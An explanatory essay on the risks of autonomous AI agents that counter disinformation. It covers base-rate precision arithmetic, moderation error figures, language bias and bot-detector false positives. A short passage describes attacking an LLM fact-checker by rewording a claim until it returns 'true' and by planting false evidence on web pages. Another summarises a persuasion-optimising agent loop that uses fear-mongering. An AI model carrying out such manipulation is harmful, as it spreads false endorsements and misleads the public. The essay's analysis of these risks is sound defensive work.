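# Risks of autonomous AI agents that act against disinformation

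## What is a defensive AI agent, and what can it do?

In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, the researcher Renée DiResta (2026) describes a program she built that monitors X for requests to fact-check posts about US elections, looks for evidence and drafts corrections. She still approves each correction before the program submits it.

DiResta's program is a modest example of a defensive agent, an AI system that finds content it judges to be disinformation and acts on it without a person starting each action. The operator is the person, company or state body that runs the agent and sets its goals, in this case DiResta. Operators give their agents very different powers. DiResta's agent can only propose a Community Note, a short piece of context that X shows on a post once enough raters with differing views agree on it. A platform's own system, by contrast, can delete an account.

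Misinformation is false or misleading content, whatever the intent of the person who shares it. Disinformation is misinformation that someone spreads with intent to deceive. Usage varies, and Rickli and Knappe's *How AI-era disinformation targets both human and machine cognition* reserves "misinformation" for falsehoods that people share unknowingly. The distinction is hard for an agent to apply because a post's wording and account history don't reliably show what its author meant. A worried parent and a paid propagandist can post the same sentence. In practice, an agent built to counter disinformation will therefore either act on false content in general or look for signs of organised deception, such as coordinated posting by many accounts.

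### The agent's loop

Designs vary, but most of them come down to six steps.

1. The agent collects posts, from a platform's internal data, a paid interface or a public queue. DiResta's program reads users' requests for notes, so people have already done part of the searching.
2. It selects candidates. A careful check of every post would cost too much, so a cheap filter comes first: keywords, a classifier's score, a sudden jump in sharing.
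3. It judges each candidate, either by comparing the claim with evidence or by asking whether the accounts behind it look genuine. In *Multi-Agentic System Leveraging Open-Source LLMs to Mitigate Disinformation Threats* (2026), several AI agents imitate the way human annotators reach a consensus about a doubtful text. Evidence can be surprisingly hard to get. DiResta found that state and local government websites often block automated retrieval, so her program has to wait for a journalist or fact-checker to repeat what an official has already published.
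4. It chooses an action, which may be to do nothing. The operator usually sets the thresholds here, for example how confident the agent must be before it hides a post.
5. It acts, or passes the proposed action to a person.
6. It learns from the result, using whatever signal the operator feeds back: ratings, replies, successful appeals. A poor signal teaches the wrong lesson. If the operator counts only successful appeals as errors, every mistake that nobody appealed goes down as a success.

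Four terms help describe how well the system identifies violations. A false positive is legitimate content or a legitimate account that the system wrongly treats as a violation. Precision is the share of the system's actions that are correct. Recall is the share of all real violations that the system finds. Prevalence is the share of all content that actually violates the rules.

### Three kinds of action

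An agent can act against content in three ways. It can post a counter-message, which is a reply, note or post meant to rebut other content (researchers who study hate speech call this counterspeech). It can send a report asking a platform or authority to act on a post or account. It can also suppress content directly, which means removing, hiding, labeling or down-ranking it, or restricting an account.

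| | Counter-message | Report | Suppress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees it | The author and anyone reading the thread | The recipient's staff or software; often not the target | The author, if the platform gives notice; other readers see a label or a gap, or notice nothing |
| How fast it takes effect | At once for a reply; after rating for a Community Note | When the recipient decides | At once |
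| How easily someone can undo it | The operator can delete it, but some people will have read it | The operator may withdraw it, but cannot reverse the recipient's decision | The platform can restore the content, usually after an appeal; lost audience does not come back |
| Who bears the cost of a mistake | The author, and readers who believe a wrong correction | The target, and reviewers who lose time | The author, and readers who never see a legitimate post |

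Readers can compare a mistaken counter-message with the original post, which stays up. Suppressing a post removes what readers would need to notice a mistake, which is why the rules on notice and appeal are so important. The European Commission explains that the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to tell users when they remove or restrict content and to give specific reasons.

A user who knows the reason for a suspension still has to get the account back. The Appeals Centre, which settles disputes between users and platforms out of court, asks platforms for the disputed material so that it can review their decisions independently. In the vast majority of its account-suspension cases, platforms could not or would not supply that material, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) describes Facebook and Instagram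 users who lost accounts through an AI system's error and whose appeals often went to more AI. These cases concern platform rules of every kind, but a user an agent mistook for a propagandist would presumably have to use the same channels.

### Degrees of autonomy

In the most cautious arrangement, a person approves each of the agent's actions, as DiResta does. The agent can then work only as fast as that person can read, and its mistakes get through only if the person misses them.

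With less supervision, the agent acts by itself while a person monitors it and can stop it. Its mistakes reach people before anyone has reviewed them, and stopping the agent only prevents later ones. The total damage depends on how quickly the person monitoring it notices a pattern of mistakes.

Alternatively, humans may review the agent's actions only when someone complains. The people it acted against must then notice what happened, know where to object and think it worth the trouble. That may be reasonable for a deleted account, but it is a weak safeguard for down-ranking, since an author whose post reaches fewer readers may never suspect that the agent intervened.

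Online platforms already routinely let software make decisions alone. The European Commission's public database of moderation decisions held about 3.8 billion entries from 367 platforms over six months, and platforms marked 43% of them as fully automated. Disinformation accounts for a small share of the entries at most. The three most common categories are miscellaneous breaches of platform terms, unsafe or prohibited products, and missing consumer information, so we can infer little from the 43% figure about agents that target false claims.

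### Who uses which action

Only a platform can suppress content directly, so platforms use that action most. Meta says AI already does half of its content review (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*). It plans to raise the share above 90% for certain formats by the end of 2026, according to The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026), which relays the Financial Times. Both figures cover rule-breaking in general, not only disinformation. In a case closer to disinformation, X announced in August 2026 that it had identified some 200,000 Chinese bot accounts, about 200 of which were posting against AI data centres (TechRadar, *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm*). X called this an investigation, so people may well have led it. X also runs AI programs that write Community Notes.

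States mostly have to ask or order platforms to act on content. According to Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules*, EU platforms must publish how many orders they receive from national authorities and how many notices they receive from users and "trusted flaggers". These counts cover all kinds of illegal content and do not show whether software or a civil servant found it. Counter-messages also appear in conflicts between states, such as the replies posted on X by the pro-Israel bot FactFinderAI.

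Volunteer groups write notes and file reports, mostly by hand as far as anyone has documented. Clear examples of such groups running their own agents are hard to find. Independent developers like DiResta lack a platform's powers and a state's authority, so they can only post counter-messages and file ordinary user reports.

### The case for automation

False stories spread faster than people can check them, and writing a careful correction takes expert time that election officials and fact-checkers rarely have. If software can write corrections of similar quality, they could appear while the rumour is still spreading.

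There is decent evidence that AI can write "pre-bunking" articles, short pieces that warn readers about a false claim before they meet it. Savat (2026), in *Using AI to fight election misinformation works, WashU research finds*, describes an experiment on such articles by researchers at Washington University in St. Louis and Caltech. Before the 2024 election, the researchers assigned each of 4,293 registered US voters one of five election rumours. Some voters read an AI-written pre-bunking article and others read a neutral text about remote work. Everyone then read a persuasive article promoting the rumour, adapted from a real Breitbart story. Confidence in the rumour rose by an average of 0.43 points on a 10-point scale among those who had read the neutral text, and fell slightly among those who had read the warning. A smaller effect remained a week later. After experts had refined the model's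 instructions, its articles worked at least as well as versions that people reviewed further.

This is stronger evidence for dropping human review of each text than for removing people altogether, because experts wrote and tuned the instructions, researchers picked the rumours, and no agent had to decide whether a stranger's post was false.

Meta says that in its latest tests, its newer moderation systems made 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and found 10% more violations (reported in Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Meta employees told the Guardian that the systems struggle with nuance, particularly outside English, and take down posts they should leave up. Both accounts could be true, since the systems can do better on average and still do worse in some languages.

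Attackers have begun to automate. According to New York Times reporting in *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), Iran, China and groups in Israel used hundreds of AI agents that opened fake accounts and posted false material with little human involvement. US officials and security researchers called the campaigns crude.

### Malicious swarms and the proposed defences

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest argument that defenders will need automation. It defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI agents that keep lasting identities and memories, work toward common goals while varying what they write, adjust as people and platforms react, need very little human oversight, and can operate on several platforms.

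Older botnets were repetitive, so detectors look for accounts whose activity is too similar to be independent. A swarm of personas with different slang and posting hours might not show that similarity. It could also test huge numbers of small changes in wording around the clock and copy the most effective ones at machine speed. A team that examines posts one by one would always be responding to an earlier version of the campaign. Schroeder and colleagues give the example of harassment, where the target may have withdrawn from public life by the time monitors have distinguished an AI campaign from ordinary criticism.

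Much of this is still projection. In October 2026, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, found no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale, and expected mixed teams of people and AI to come first. It is also unclear how much such campaigns achieve. In the Russian Internet Research Agency's 2016 operation on Twitter, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge this, but think AI could overcome that operation's limits. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, treats the effect of AI-assisted campaigns on public opinion as an open question. If a campaign changes few minds, waiting an hour for human approval does little harm, and the argument from speed is much weaker.

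Most of the defences that Schroeder and colleagues propose do not involve answering anyone:

- Platforms would run continuous detectors for statistically unusual coordination, with public audits. The detectors would examine whether accounts are authentic and independent, which spares the platform from ruling on what is true.
- Users could switch on "AI shields" that label likely swarm posts and let them hide or down-rank such posts. Swarms might game these with false reports.
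- Researchers would build simulated swarms to find the detectors' weak points before attackers do.
- Passkeys and cryptographic attestations would make mass fake accounts more expensive. Dissidents and whistleblowers need anonymity, so people should be able to verify themselves and still post without a name.
- An "AI Influence Observatory", a network of academic, non-governmental and multilateral bodies, would pool evidence and publish verified incident reports.
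- Platforms would stop paying for content that swarms spread, discount fake engagement in their rankings and publish audited figures on bot traffic.

Schroeder and colleagues propose defensive agents for manipulation that gets past these measures, but call them "perhaps the most perilous countermeasure" because a government could use them to drown out dissent. They would accept such agents only with independent oversight, criteria for "manipulation" that the public can audit, and a clear watermark on every message. The agents would act only after someone had detected and verified manipulation, and would post sparingly, since a flood of synthetic rebuttals could also push out human voices. The proposal has them counter-message, warn and inform, but not report or suppress. Schroeder and colleagues also don't expect well-meaning swarms to win a symmetrical contest, because outrage travels further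 than civility and honest defenders cannot use impersonation or exploit emotions as attackers do.

### How one system works

*A Multi-Stage Agentic Framework for Effective Counter-Narrative Generation and Refinement* (Kronfeld, Gogawale et al., September 2026) presents a design for the counter-messaging part of such an agent. The design targets pro-Russian narratives about the war in Ukraine, which mix misinformation and hate speech.

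The researchers collected English-language posts from X by keyword and grouped about 10,000 of them under three recurring claims. A language model then wrote 390 rebuttals, 130 for each claim, covering every combination of 13 rhetorical techniques and 10 writing styles. Five politics students compared the rebuttals in pairs. Repetition in an emotional style ranked as most persuasive, fear-mongering in an empathic style as most emotionally engaging, and "card stacking" (giving only the evidence that favours one side) in a metaphorical style as most shareable.

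The researchers used these winning pairs as the starting point for a loop of agents, which they ran on 20 narratives. A generator writes a rebuttal. Eighteen evaluator agents, each imitating a real pro-Russian user based on that person's posts, score it from 0 to 100 and list its strengths and weaknesses. A mediator agent summarizes the comments as five good and five bad points per measure, and a manager agent uses these to rewrite the generator's instructions. Another agent condenses the evaluators' memories every five rounds. The loop stops after 25 rounds, or after eight without improvement.

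At first, two human judges agreed with the scores only on persuasiveness, and only where the gap in scores was large. They also complained of bad grammar and misused emojis. After the researchers added instructions about natural writing, the same judges preferred the refined rebuttals to unrefined ones in more than 80% of comparisons.

In the final test, the simulated users rated the persuasiveness of the original narratives at an average of 91 out of 100 when they saw a narrative alone, 57 when they also saw a plain AI rebuttal, and 50 when they saw a refined one instead. The drop is large, but these users were the same 18 personas that had helped to shape the rebuttals, now running on a different model. Kronfeld and colleagues posted nothing online, so it is not known how actual supporters of Russia would respond.

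The system also automates only part of the process. The researchers chose the narratives, so no agent had to judge a live post or decide whether to answer it. No one checked the individual rebuttals for factual accuracy, and the scoring rewarded persuasion, emotion and shareability. Kronfeld and colleagues maintain that their framework excludes deceptive tactics, but this is hard to reconcile with its use of fear-mongering and card stacking as starting points. They acknowledge that the same architecture could optimise harmful messages as easily as rebuttals, so they withheld the refined instructions.

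## How often does automated detection pick the wrong target?

In the experiment on pro-Russian narratives, researchers chose the false claims in advance. An agent on a live platform has to find them itself, among posts that are mostly legitimate. When disinformation is rare, even a detector that performs well in tests can flag more legitimate posts than false ones.

### The base-rate calculation

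Suppose that 10,000 of 1,000,000 posts, or 1%, are disinformation. A detector with 90% recall correctly flags 9,000 of them. If it also wrongly flags 2% of the 990,000 legitimate posts, it makes 19,800 wrong flags, more than twice the number of correct ones. Its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is therefore 9,000 out of 28,800, or 31%.

The 2% is the detector's false-positive rate, the share of legitimate content that it wrongly flags. If its engineers get this down to 0.1%, the wrong flags fall to 990 and precision rises to about 90%. The general formula is:

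precision = (recall × prevalence) ÷ [recall × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence)]

The same result can be expressed as odds. Before the detector runs, the odds that a post is disinformation are 1 to 99. A flag multiplies those odds by recall divided by the false-positive rate, which here is 90% ÷ 2% = 45. A flag is strong evidence, but it raises the odds only to 45 to 99, so a flagged post is still probably not disinformation.

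Prevalence matters as much as the quality of the detector. With recall fixed at 90%, precision comes out as follows:

| Prevalence | False-positive rate of 2% | False-positive rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 83% | 99% |
| 1% | 31% | 90% |
| 0.1% | 4% | 47% |

It is unclear which row applies to disinformation, partly because that depends on how strictly one defines the term. Other violations give some idea of how rare rule-breaking content can be. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts prevalence on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026 at 0.07–0.08% for adult nudity and sexual activity, and at 0.20–0.21% for violent and graphic content. These figures cover what remains after Meta's own enforcement, so a detector that scans everything would encounter somewhat more. At a prevalence of 0.08%, a detector with 90% recall would need a false-positive rate of about 0.008%,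 or eight wrong flags per 100,000 legitimate posts, to reach 90% precision.

An operator can improve precision by requiring more confidence before the agent acts, but this lowers recall. Suppose a stricter threshold in the original example cuts the false-positive rate to 0.1% but also halves recall, to 45%. Precision is then 82%, but the agent misses 5,500 of the 10,000 disinformation posts. This seems a good trade for an agent that removes posts, while an agent that only passes posts to a human reviewer can tolerate many more wrong flags.

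Operators can also raise the prevalence of disinformation among the posts that the agent examines. If a simple filter first discards most ordinary posts, so that 10% of the remainder are disinformation, the formula gives 83% precision instead of 31%, even with the 2% false-positive rate. The actual gain is likely to be smaller, because the legitimate posts that remain after filtering for suspicious wording are the ones that look most like disinformation, and the detector will probably get more than 2% of them wrong.

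### What Meta's error figures mean

Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) contain the company's first global estimates of precision, the share of removals that were correct. Users produced hundreds of billions of pieces of content on Facebook and Instagram that quarter. Meta removed less than 1% of that content for breaking its rules, and less than 0.1% of all content was removed by mistake. Precision was more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, so roughly one removal in ten was a mistake. The Post Millennial, a conservative outlet relaying Meta's report, puts false positives at 36.5 million on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram, or about 53 million in three months.

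All these numbers describe the same mistakes, measured against different totals. The mistakes are a tiny fraction of everything users posted. Even if "hundreds of billions" means only 200 billion, 53 million is less than 0.03% of the total. But they are about 10% of what Meta removed. The share of all content is useful to a user wondering whether their next post will stay up, but someone deciding whether an agent should remove posts without approval needs to know what share of its removals are wrong.

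The share of all content that is wrongly flagged is also easy to keep low, even when most flags are wrong. If 0.05% of a million posts are violations, a detector with 90% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate flags 450 posts correctly and about 1,000 wrongly. Its operator could truthfully announce that it wrongly flags only 0.1% of all content, but its precision would be 31%, the same as that of the poor detector in the first example.

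According to Meta's *Precision* (2025), the company estimates precision from samples of the content it acted on. Reviewers label each sampled item as a violation or not. Two people may label the same item, and a third decides if they disagree. Sampling also catches mistakes that nobody appealed. However, the samples cover only "the majority" of enforcement actions. The reviewers also apply Meta's own policies, so a removal under an overly broad policy still counts as correct.

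Mistakes can also increase suddenly. In the last quarter of 2025, false positives more than doubled "during a very brief period" because of a bug, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). Meta does not say how long the period lasted or what the bug was. Facebook and Instagram had averaged around 570,000 wrong removals a day in the previous quarter, so a doubling would mean at least half a million more each day. Precision then recovered or improved, and Meta put it at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026.

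Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) said that enforcement mistakes in the US had fallen by more than 75% since the company began to reduce over-enforcement that January. It is hard to say how much of this improvement comes from better detection, because a platform also makes fewer mistakes if it removes less. Social Media Today, a trade publication, pointed to a marked drop in proactive enforcement in one problem area and argued that users were seeing more harmful content as a result. Meta would have to publish recall as well as precision to settle the question.

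### No separate figure for disinformation

All of Meta's figures cover its policies as a whole, from spam to nudity, so they do not show how well it handles false claims. Its *Cross-Policy Data* page lists precision and false positives among these aggregate measures. Meta must have finer numbers internally, because its *False Positive Volume* (2025) describes how it measures precision separately for each type of harm, multiplies by the number of actions and adds up the results. When it has too few samples for one type, it uses the precision of the next broader group.

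Meta reports each category separately because spam would otherwise dominate the totals. Each quarter, it acts on hundreds of millions of pieces of spam on Facebook but fewer than 10 million pieces of content for violence and incitement. Suppose a platform removes 300 million pieces of spam with 95% precision and 5 million pieces of disinformation with 50% precision. Its overall precision is 94.3%, even though half of its disinformation removals are wrong.

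No large platform is known to publish precision for disinformation alone. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report indicators of accuracy and a possible error rate for their automated moderation, but not a separate rate for false claims. Under the EU's code on disinformation, Meta counts the advertisements it removes for harmful misinformation, but this count does not separate correct removals from mistaken ones. Evidence on the errors of disinformation detectors must therefore come mostly from related areas, such as terrorism and hate speech, and from studies by outsiders.

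### Errors differ between languages

According to a widely quoted figure, Facebook wrongly treated harmless Arabic posts as terrorist content 77% of the time. The figure comes from the internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, disclosed in 2021. ISD, a research organisation that reviewed some of these documents for Politico, dates them to late 2020.

Sources disagree about whether people or software made the mistakes behind the 77% figure. In MPR News' *Facebook's language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism* (2021), an Associated Press story based on the documents, the figure comes from an unnamed internal report and describes human moderators. *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (2026), a post by the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, attributes the mistakes to Facebook's detection algorithms. The Associated Press story is closer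 to the source, but it also quotes an internal document that attributes "a lot of false positives" to artificial-intelligence filters. The figure may well describe the combined output of software and people.

A bigger problem is that the denominator is unclear. Taken literally, both versions give a false-positive rate, meaning that Facebook flagged more than three-quarters of all harmless Arabic posts. That would have made the site unusable in Arabic. The internal report more plausibly meant that 77% of the Arabic posts that Facebook had treated as terrorist content were harmless. Precision would then have been 23%, which is terrible but quite possible for a rare violation. The original wording would settle the question. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, says that anyone who registers can search Harvard's FBarchive, which holds more than 800 of the leaked documents. Until someone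 cites the original page, the figure is best treated as a sign of serious trouble in one category in 2020, not as an error rate for Arabic moderation today.

The causes of these errors are easier to establish. Arabic has some 30 dialects, and the MPR News story describes mostly Moroccan moderators who struggled with dialects other than their own and sometimes resorted to Google Translate. Facebook's own records showed mistakes in nearly half of the Arabic takedowns that users appealed. During the Gaza war of May 2021, Instagram briefly banned the hashtag #AlAqsa because the company had confused the Jerusalem mosque it refers to with a terrorist group. The same documents also describe failures to catch hate speech. Facebook had no bank of hate-speech terms for Afghanistan, and it lacked filters and moderators with enough Hindi and Bengali to catch anti-Muslim hate speech in India.

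Detection tools that differ between languages can also bias a platform's decisions in a conflict. BSR, a consultancy that Meta commissioned to review its conduct during the 2021 war, found that the company had an Arabic "hostile speech classifier" but no Hebrew equivalent (The Intercept, 2022). The Arabic classifier also worked badly. This would probably lead to more wrongful removals in Arabic and more missed violations in Hebrew, even if nobody at Meta wanted to favour either side.

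Ordinary speakers of a language may also interpret a platform's rules differently from the platform itself. Magdy, Mubarak and Salminen (2025), in *Who Should Set the Standards?*, collected 448 Arabic posts that Facebook had deleted, mostly about the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Ten Arab annotators judged each post. In about 60% of their judgements they found no breach of Facebook's standards, and in 71% they said the post should have stayed up. These figures do not measure Facebook's error rate, because users supplied the posts and were presumably keenest to share deletions they resented, and the annotators were not trained moderators. But the gap is large enough to suggest that Facebook and many Arabic speakers understood the rules differently.

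Facebook, for example, long removed posts that contained the Arabic word "shahid", which usually translates as "martyr". According to Magdy and colleagues, the company lifted that ban in 2024 and now removes such posts only if they break another rule. Some users had already evaded the filters by writing Arabic in its ancient form, without dots on the letters, which the software could not read.

Newer language models handle many more languages than the classifiers of 2020, but developers still need accurate labels to test them, and those remain scarce for some languages. EFF cites a 2025 report by the Center for Democracy and Technology that found inconsistent and biased labels in datasets for Maghrebi Arabic and Kiswahili, partly because companies hire too few annotators who speak them. An operator who tests an agent against bad labels will not notice when the agent is wrong.

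### Satire, quotation and facts that change

Some mistakes would happen even in a language the system handles well. A satirical post states something false on purpose and relies on readers to see the joke. A journalist who debunks a rumour has to repeat it, so the article shares most of its words with the rumour. A system that compares texts by similarity is liable to flag both. This is a particular problem for a defensive agent, because the people who write most about disinformation are often trying to expose it. In a Polish field experiment, some automated replies also went to posts that the classifier had mislabelled.

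Moderation can also remove records of abuse. The MPR News story reports that archives of the Syrian civil war disappeared from Facebook and that scores of Palestinian journalists lost their accounts. Under the company's rules on dangerous organisations, criticising, satirising or merely mentioning a listed group could lead to a takedown. These are counterterrorism cases, but an agent looking for wartime propaganda would encounter the same footage and slogans, and would have to work out whether the poster was endorsing or documenting them.

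The accepted view of a claim can also change after the agent acts. In February 2021 Facebook began removing claims that Covid-19 was man-made, but it stopped in May as the debate over the virus's origin reopened. A detector that followed the February rule perfectly would have scored 100% on Meta's measure of precision, because Meta judges removals against the policy in force. Operators can limit the damage by recording the date of each decision and the evidence for it, then rechecking decisions when the evidence changes. They can also have the agent leave alone claims on which the evidence is still limited.

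Intent is a separate source of error, because a false post is disinformation only if the person posting it means to deceive. Suppose a detector identifies false posts perfectly, on a platform where 80% of the people who post falsehoods believe them. An operator who treats everyone flagged as spreading disinformation will be right about only 20% of them. This may not matter much if the agent only posts a polite correction, which is useful to a sincere person too, but it matters a great deal if the agent suspends accounts or publicly accuses people of working for a foreign state.

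### Real people labelled as bots

Many operators would rather look for fake accounts than judge what is true. That requires a reliable way to tell fake accounts from real ones, and academic bot detectors have a poor record.

The best-known detector for Twitter was Botometer, which scored each account on how much it resembled a bot. In *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020) tested it on 4,134 English and German accounts already known to be bots or humans. Over three months, some accounts' scores changed enough that their classification would have switched between human and bot, even at cautious thresholds. Botometer's performance also depended on the account's language. They concluded that most social-science studies using the tool would unknowingly count many people as bots and many bots as people.

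For *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* (2022), Gallwitz and Kreil inspected hundreds of accounts that published studies had counted as social bots, and found no bots among them. Most of the accounts clearly belonged to people who used Twitter in ordinary ways. Inspection by hand can miss a well-disguised bot, so some of the accounts may have been bots. Still, the base-rate formula predicts a high share of false positives where bots are rare. If 1% of accounts are bots and a detector wrongly flags 5% of humans, then even if it catches every bot, about five in six flagged accounts belong to people.

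High accuracy on test datasets is weak evidence that a detector will work in practice. *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets for Twitter Bot Detection* (Hays et al., 2023) found that simple rules based on a few account features did nearly as well as sophisticated detectors on most of the standard datasets. Detectors trained on some datasets did badly on others. They seem to have learned how particular researchers collected their bots rather than what bots have in common. This work predates accounts run by modern language models, which should be harder to tell from people. Detectors that look for coordination among many accounts avoid some of these problems, but they can flag fans, activists and members of a congregation, who also coordinate.

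The Hamilton 68 dashboard shows how news outlets can repeat such labels once they are public. The Alliance for Securing Democracy, a project of the German Marshall Fund, launched it in August 2017 to display what some 600 Twitter accounts were sharing. Researchers, rather than an autonomous agent, had selected the accounts. The Alliance linked them to Russian influence efforts but kept the list secret. News outlets still cited the dashboard in many stories about what "Russian bots" were promoting.

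Twitter staff were alarmed when they worked out which accounts were on the list. In January 2023 the journalist Matt Taibbi published some of their emails and reported that only 36 of the 644 accounts had been registered in Russia. Yoel Roth, who later ran Twitter's trust and safety team, had warned colleagues that the dashboard led people to mistake conservative American conversations for Russian ones. The Alliance answered that it had always stated in its published method that some accounts belonged to people who amplified Russian themes without any tie to Moscow, and that journalists had ignored this.

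The place of registration is weak evidence, since Russian operators often posed as Americans. The Alliance is also right about its published method. But keeping the list secret was a serious fault, because real people on it could not find out they were listed and outsiders could not measure its precision. A defensive agent that keeps a hidden list of suspect accounts would have the same weakness and could add names far faster.

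### How matching systems repeat one mistake

Platforms apply some past moderation decisions to new posts. Once a reviewer decides that an image breaks the rules, Meta can add it to a Media Matching Service bank, a store of known violations. Software then finds and removes copies automatically, which saves a great deal of work when the original decision is right.

The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) decision concerns a post that automated detection wrongly targeted. The Board is an independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions. In September 2020, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon as political criticism of police violence. It resembled the crest of the National Police but showed figures in police uniforms attacking another figure. Sixteen months later, Meta removed the post because the cartoon matched an image in a bank used for automated detection.

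According to Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, the company first removed the cartoon under its policy on dangerous individuals and organisations. The user appealed, and a second review upheld the removal, this time under the policy on violence and incitement. After the Oversight Board selected the case, Meta decided that the cartoon had broken no rule.

By then many other people had lost posts with the same image. The Oversight Board found that 215 users appealed and 98% of them won, which is about 211 successful appeals over a single entry in the bank. Meta restored those posts one at a time but left the cartoon in the bank, where it could trigger more removals, until the case reached the Board. Meta's process had not prompted a review of the original decision, even after so many successful appeals.

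A defensive agent's equivalent of the image bank is a store of claims already judged false. An agent that checks a claim once and then acts on every paraphrase of it repeats that judgement, right or wrong, thousands of times. A thousand removals that depend on one decision provide about as much information on the agent's judgement as one removal, so a large sample can be misleading. Agents that share a language model are likely to make the same mistakes, so they cannot check each other as independent reviewers would. The Oversight Board told Meta to improve its procedures for quickly taking legitimate content out of the banks. An agent could do some of this automatically, for instance by suspending a stored verdict after a few successful appeals until a person has reviewed it.

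### Language models as fact-checkers

Newer agents use a language model to judge a claim instead of comparing it with known examples. The model can use context that older classifiers missed, such as a sentence that introduces a quotation as false. Its accuracy depends heavily on the test.

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, gave ChatGPT 40 political headlines, half of them true. It rejected 90% of the false headlines but confirmed only 15% of the true ones. It called 20% of the true headlines false and was unsure about the rest. When people saw these verdicts, they believed the true headlines that ChatGPT had called false less.

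With equal numbers of true and false headlines, these results give a precision of 82% for the verdict "false". On the million posts in the first example, where only 1% are disinformation, the same error rates would produce 9,000 correct flags and 198,000 wrong ones, a precision of about 4%. Researchers often include many false claims in their tests so that they can measure recall, but an operator cannot assume that precision on a live platform will match precision in such a test.

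A larger study tested more capable models. DeVerna and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek on more than 6,000 claims that the American fact-checking site PolitiFact had already rated. The models did poorly without help. Versions that reason at length before answering gained little, and web search helped only moderately, even though PolitiFact's verdicts were online. When the researchers supplied summaries of relevant PolitiFact articles, the average score more than tripled. (The score, macro F1, combines precision and recall for each possible verdict and averages the results.)

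The summaries often contained the answer, so the improvement mainly shows that models can match a claim to a verdict that people have already reached. PolitiFact's scale is also harder than a choice between true and false, because it has fine gradations such as "mostly false" and "half true".

Models have improved a great deal since both studies, so the error rates of an agent built in late 2026 should be lower. The shortage of evidence is harder to fix with a better model. A new rumour has no published fact-check, and an agent may be unable to retrieve an official denial, as DiResta found. In those cases an agent should return "not enough evidence", and its operator should not count that answer as a failure.

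Platforms have reported gains on narrower tasks. In one test, Meta found that recent language models detected accounts impersonating celebrities better than both its existing automation and its human reviewers. Impersonation checks have fairly clear answers because the system can compare the account with the real person's. Professional fact-checkers sometimes disagree, however, about whether a politician's claim about unemployment is misleading. Even an accurate verdict may not justify action. Some AI-written notes on X, for example, are accurate but respond to posts that did not need a note.

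### A taxonomy of fact-checking risks

Accuracy scores do not measure what happens after a wrong verdict. *Taxonomy of Risks on Automated Fact-Checking Systems Considering its Propagation* (Yajima, Oka and Okubo, 2026) traces mistakes through three stages: risk factors, such as biased training data or a fabricated input; hazardous situations, such as a wrong verdict or a misleading explanation; and harms to people, such as defamation or the spread of a rumour. It links the stages with a fault tree, a diagram that shows which conditions can produce each harm.

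The taxonomy lists 32 risks, of which 17 can arise in normal use and 15 through an attack. Many of the attack risks are similar to those in normal use. For example, a model may reach a wrong verdict because it invented a fact or because someone planted false evidence on a web page it was likely to consult.

One attack exploits the fact that a language model can give different answers to the same question. An attacker submits the claim that an earthquake was man-made, rewords it slightly until the system calls it true, and then publishes that verdict as proof. Even if the checker were right 98% of the time and each attempt were independent, 50 attempts would have about a 64% chance of producing at least one false endorsement. Limiting repeated queries would help, as would giving one stored verdict for all versions of a claim, though a stored verdict can also repeat a mistake, as Meta's image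 bank did.

Yajima and colleagues applied the taxonomy to DEFAME, an open-source fact-checking system. DEFAME chooses tools such as web search, reverse image search or geolocation, uses them to collect evidence, summarises the evidence, compares it with the claim, reaches a verdict and writes a justification. It can repeat the process up to three times if necessary. The researchers diagrammed how data moves through these steps and marked where each risk could occur. They found causes in DEFAME and in the outside models, tools and search engines it relies on. The risks could harm users and, if a user posted a result online, third parties.

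They also compared their list with STRIDE, a standard method for finding security threats such as tampering and the disclosure of private information. Using STRIDE, they found threats at nearly every point in the diagram, but the method has no category for defamation or the spread of false claims. Their own list leaves out general security threats, so a developer would need both.

The researchers' analysis of DEFAME was theoretical. They did not attack it or measure how often any of the risks occurs, and they leave estimating likelihood to future work. The taxonomy is useful as a checklist, but an operator cannot use it to decide which risks to fix first.

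The DEFAME analysis also fits defensive agents imperfectly, because in it a person reads the verdict and chooses whether to post it, and so has a chance to notice an error. No one has that chance when an agent posts or removes content by itself. Yajima and colleagues suggest warning users that the AI may be mistaken, but a warning does little for a stranger whose post the agent has hidden. In adapting an earlier list of generative AI risks, they also set aside "illegal surveillance and censorship" as irrelevant to automated fact-checking. That is defensible for a tool that only returns a verdict, but censorship is one of the main risks of an agent that can suppress posts.

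## Do automated replies persuade people or provoke them?

An agent that correctly identifies a false post may still make things worse by replying. The reply is usually public and goes to a stranger who did not ask for it. The stranger may delete the post, ignore the reply or start an argument.

Researchers have tested automated replies on real Twitter users for about a decade. Some replies improved people's behaviour slightly, some worsened it slightly, and many had no measurable effect. Most of the experiments targeted hate speech. The main trial on false news used a standard message with a link. In the two field trials of AI-written replies, people checked both the targets and the messages. None of the experiments tested a fully autonomous agent against disinformation.

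### Early success against racist abuse
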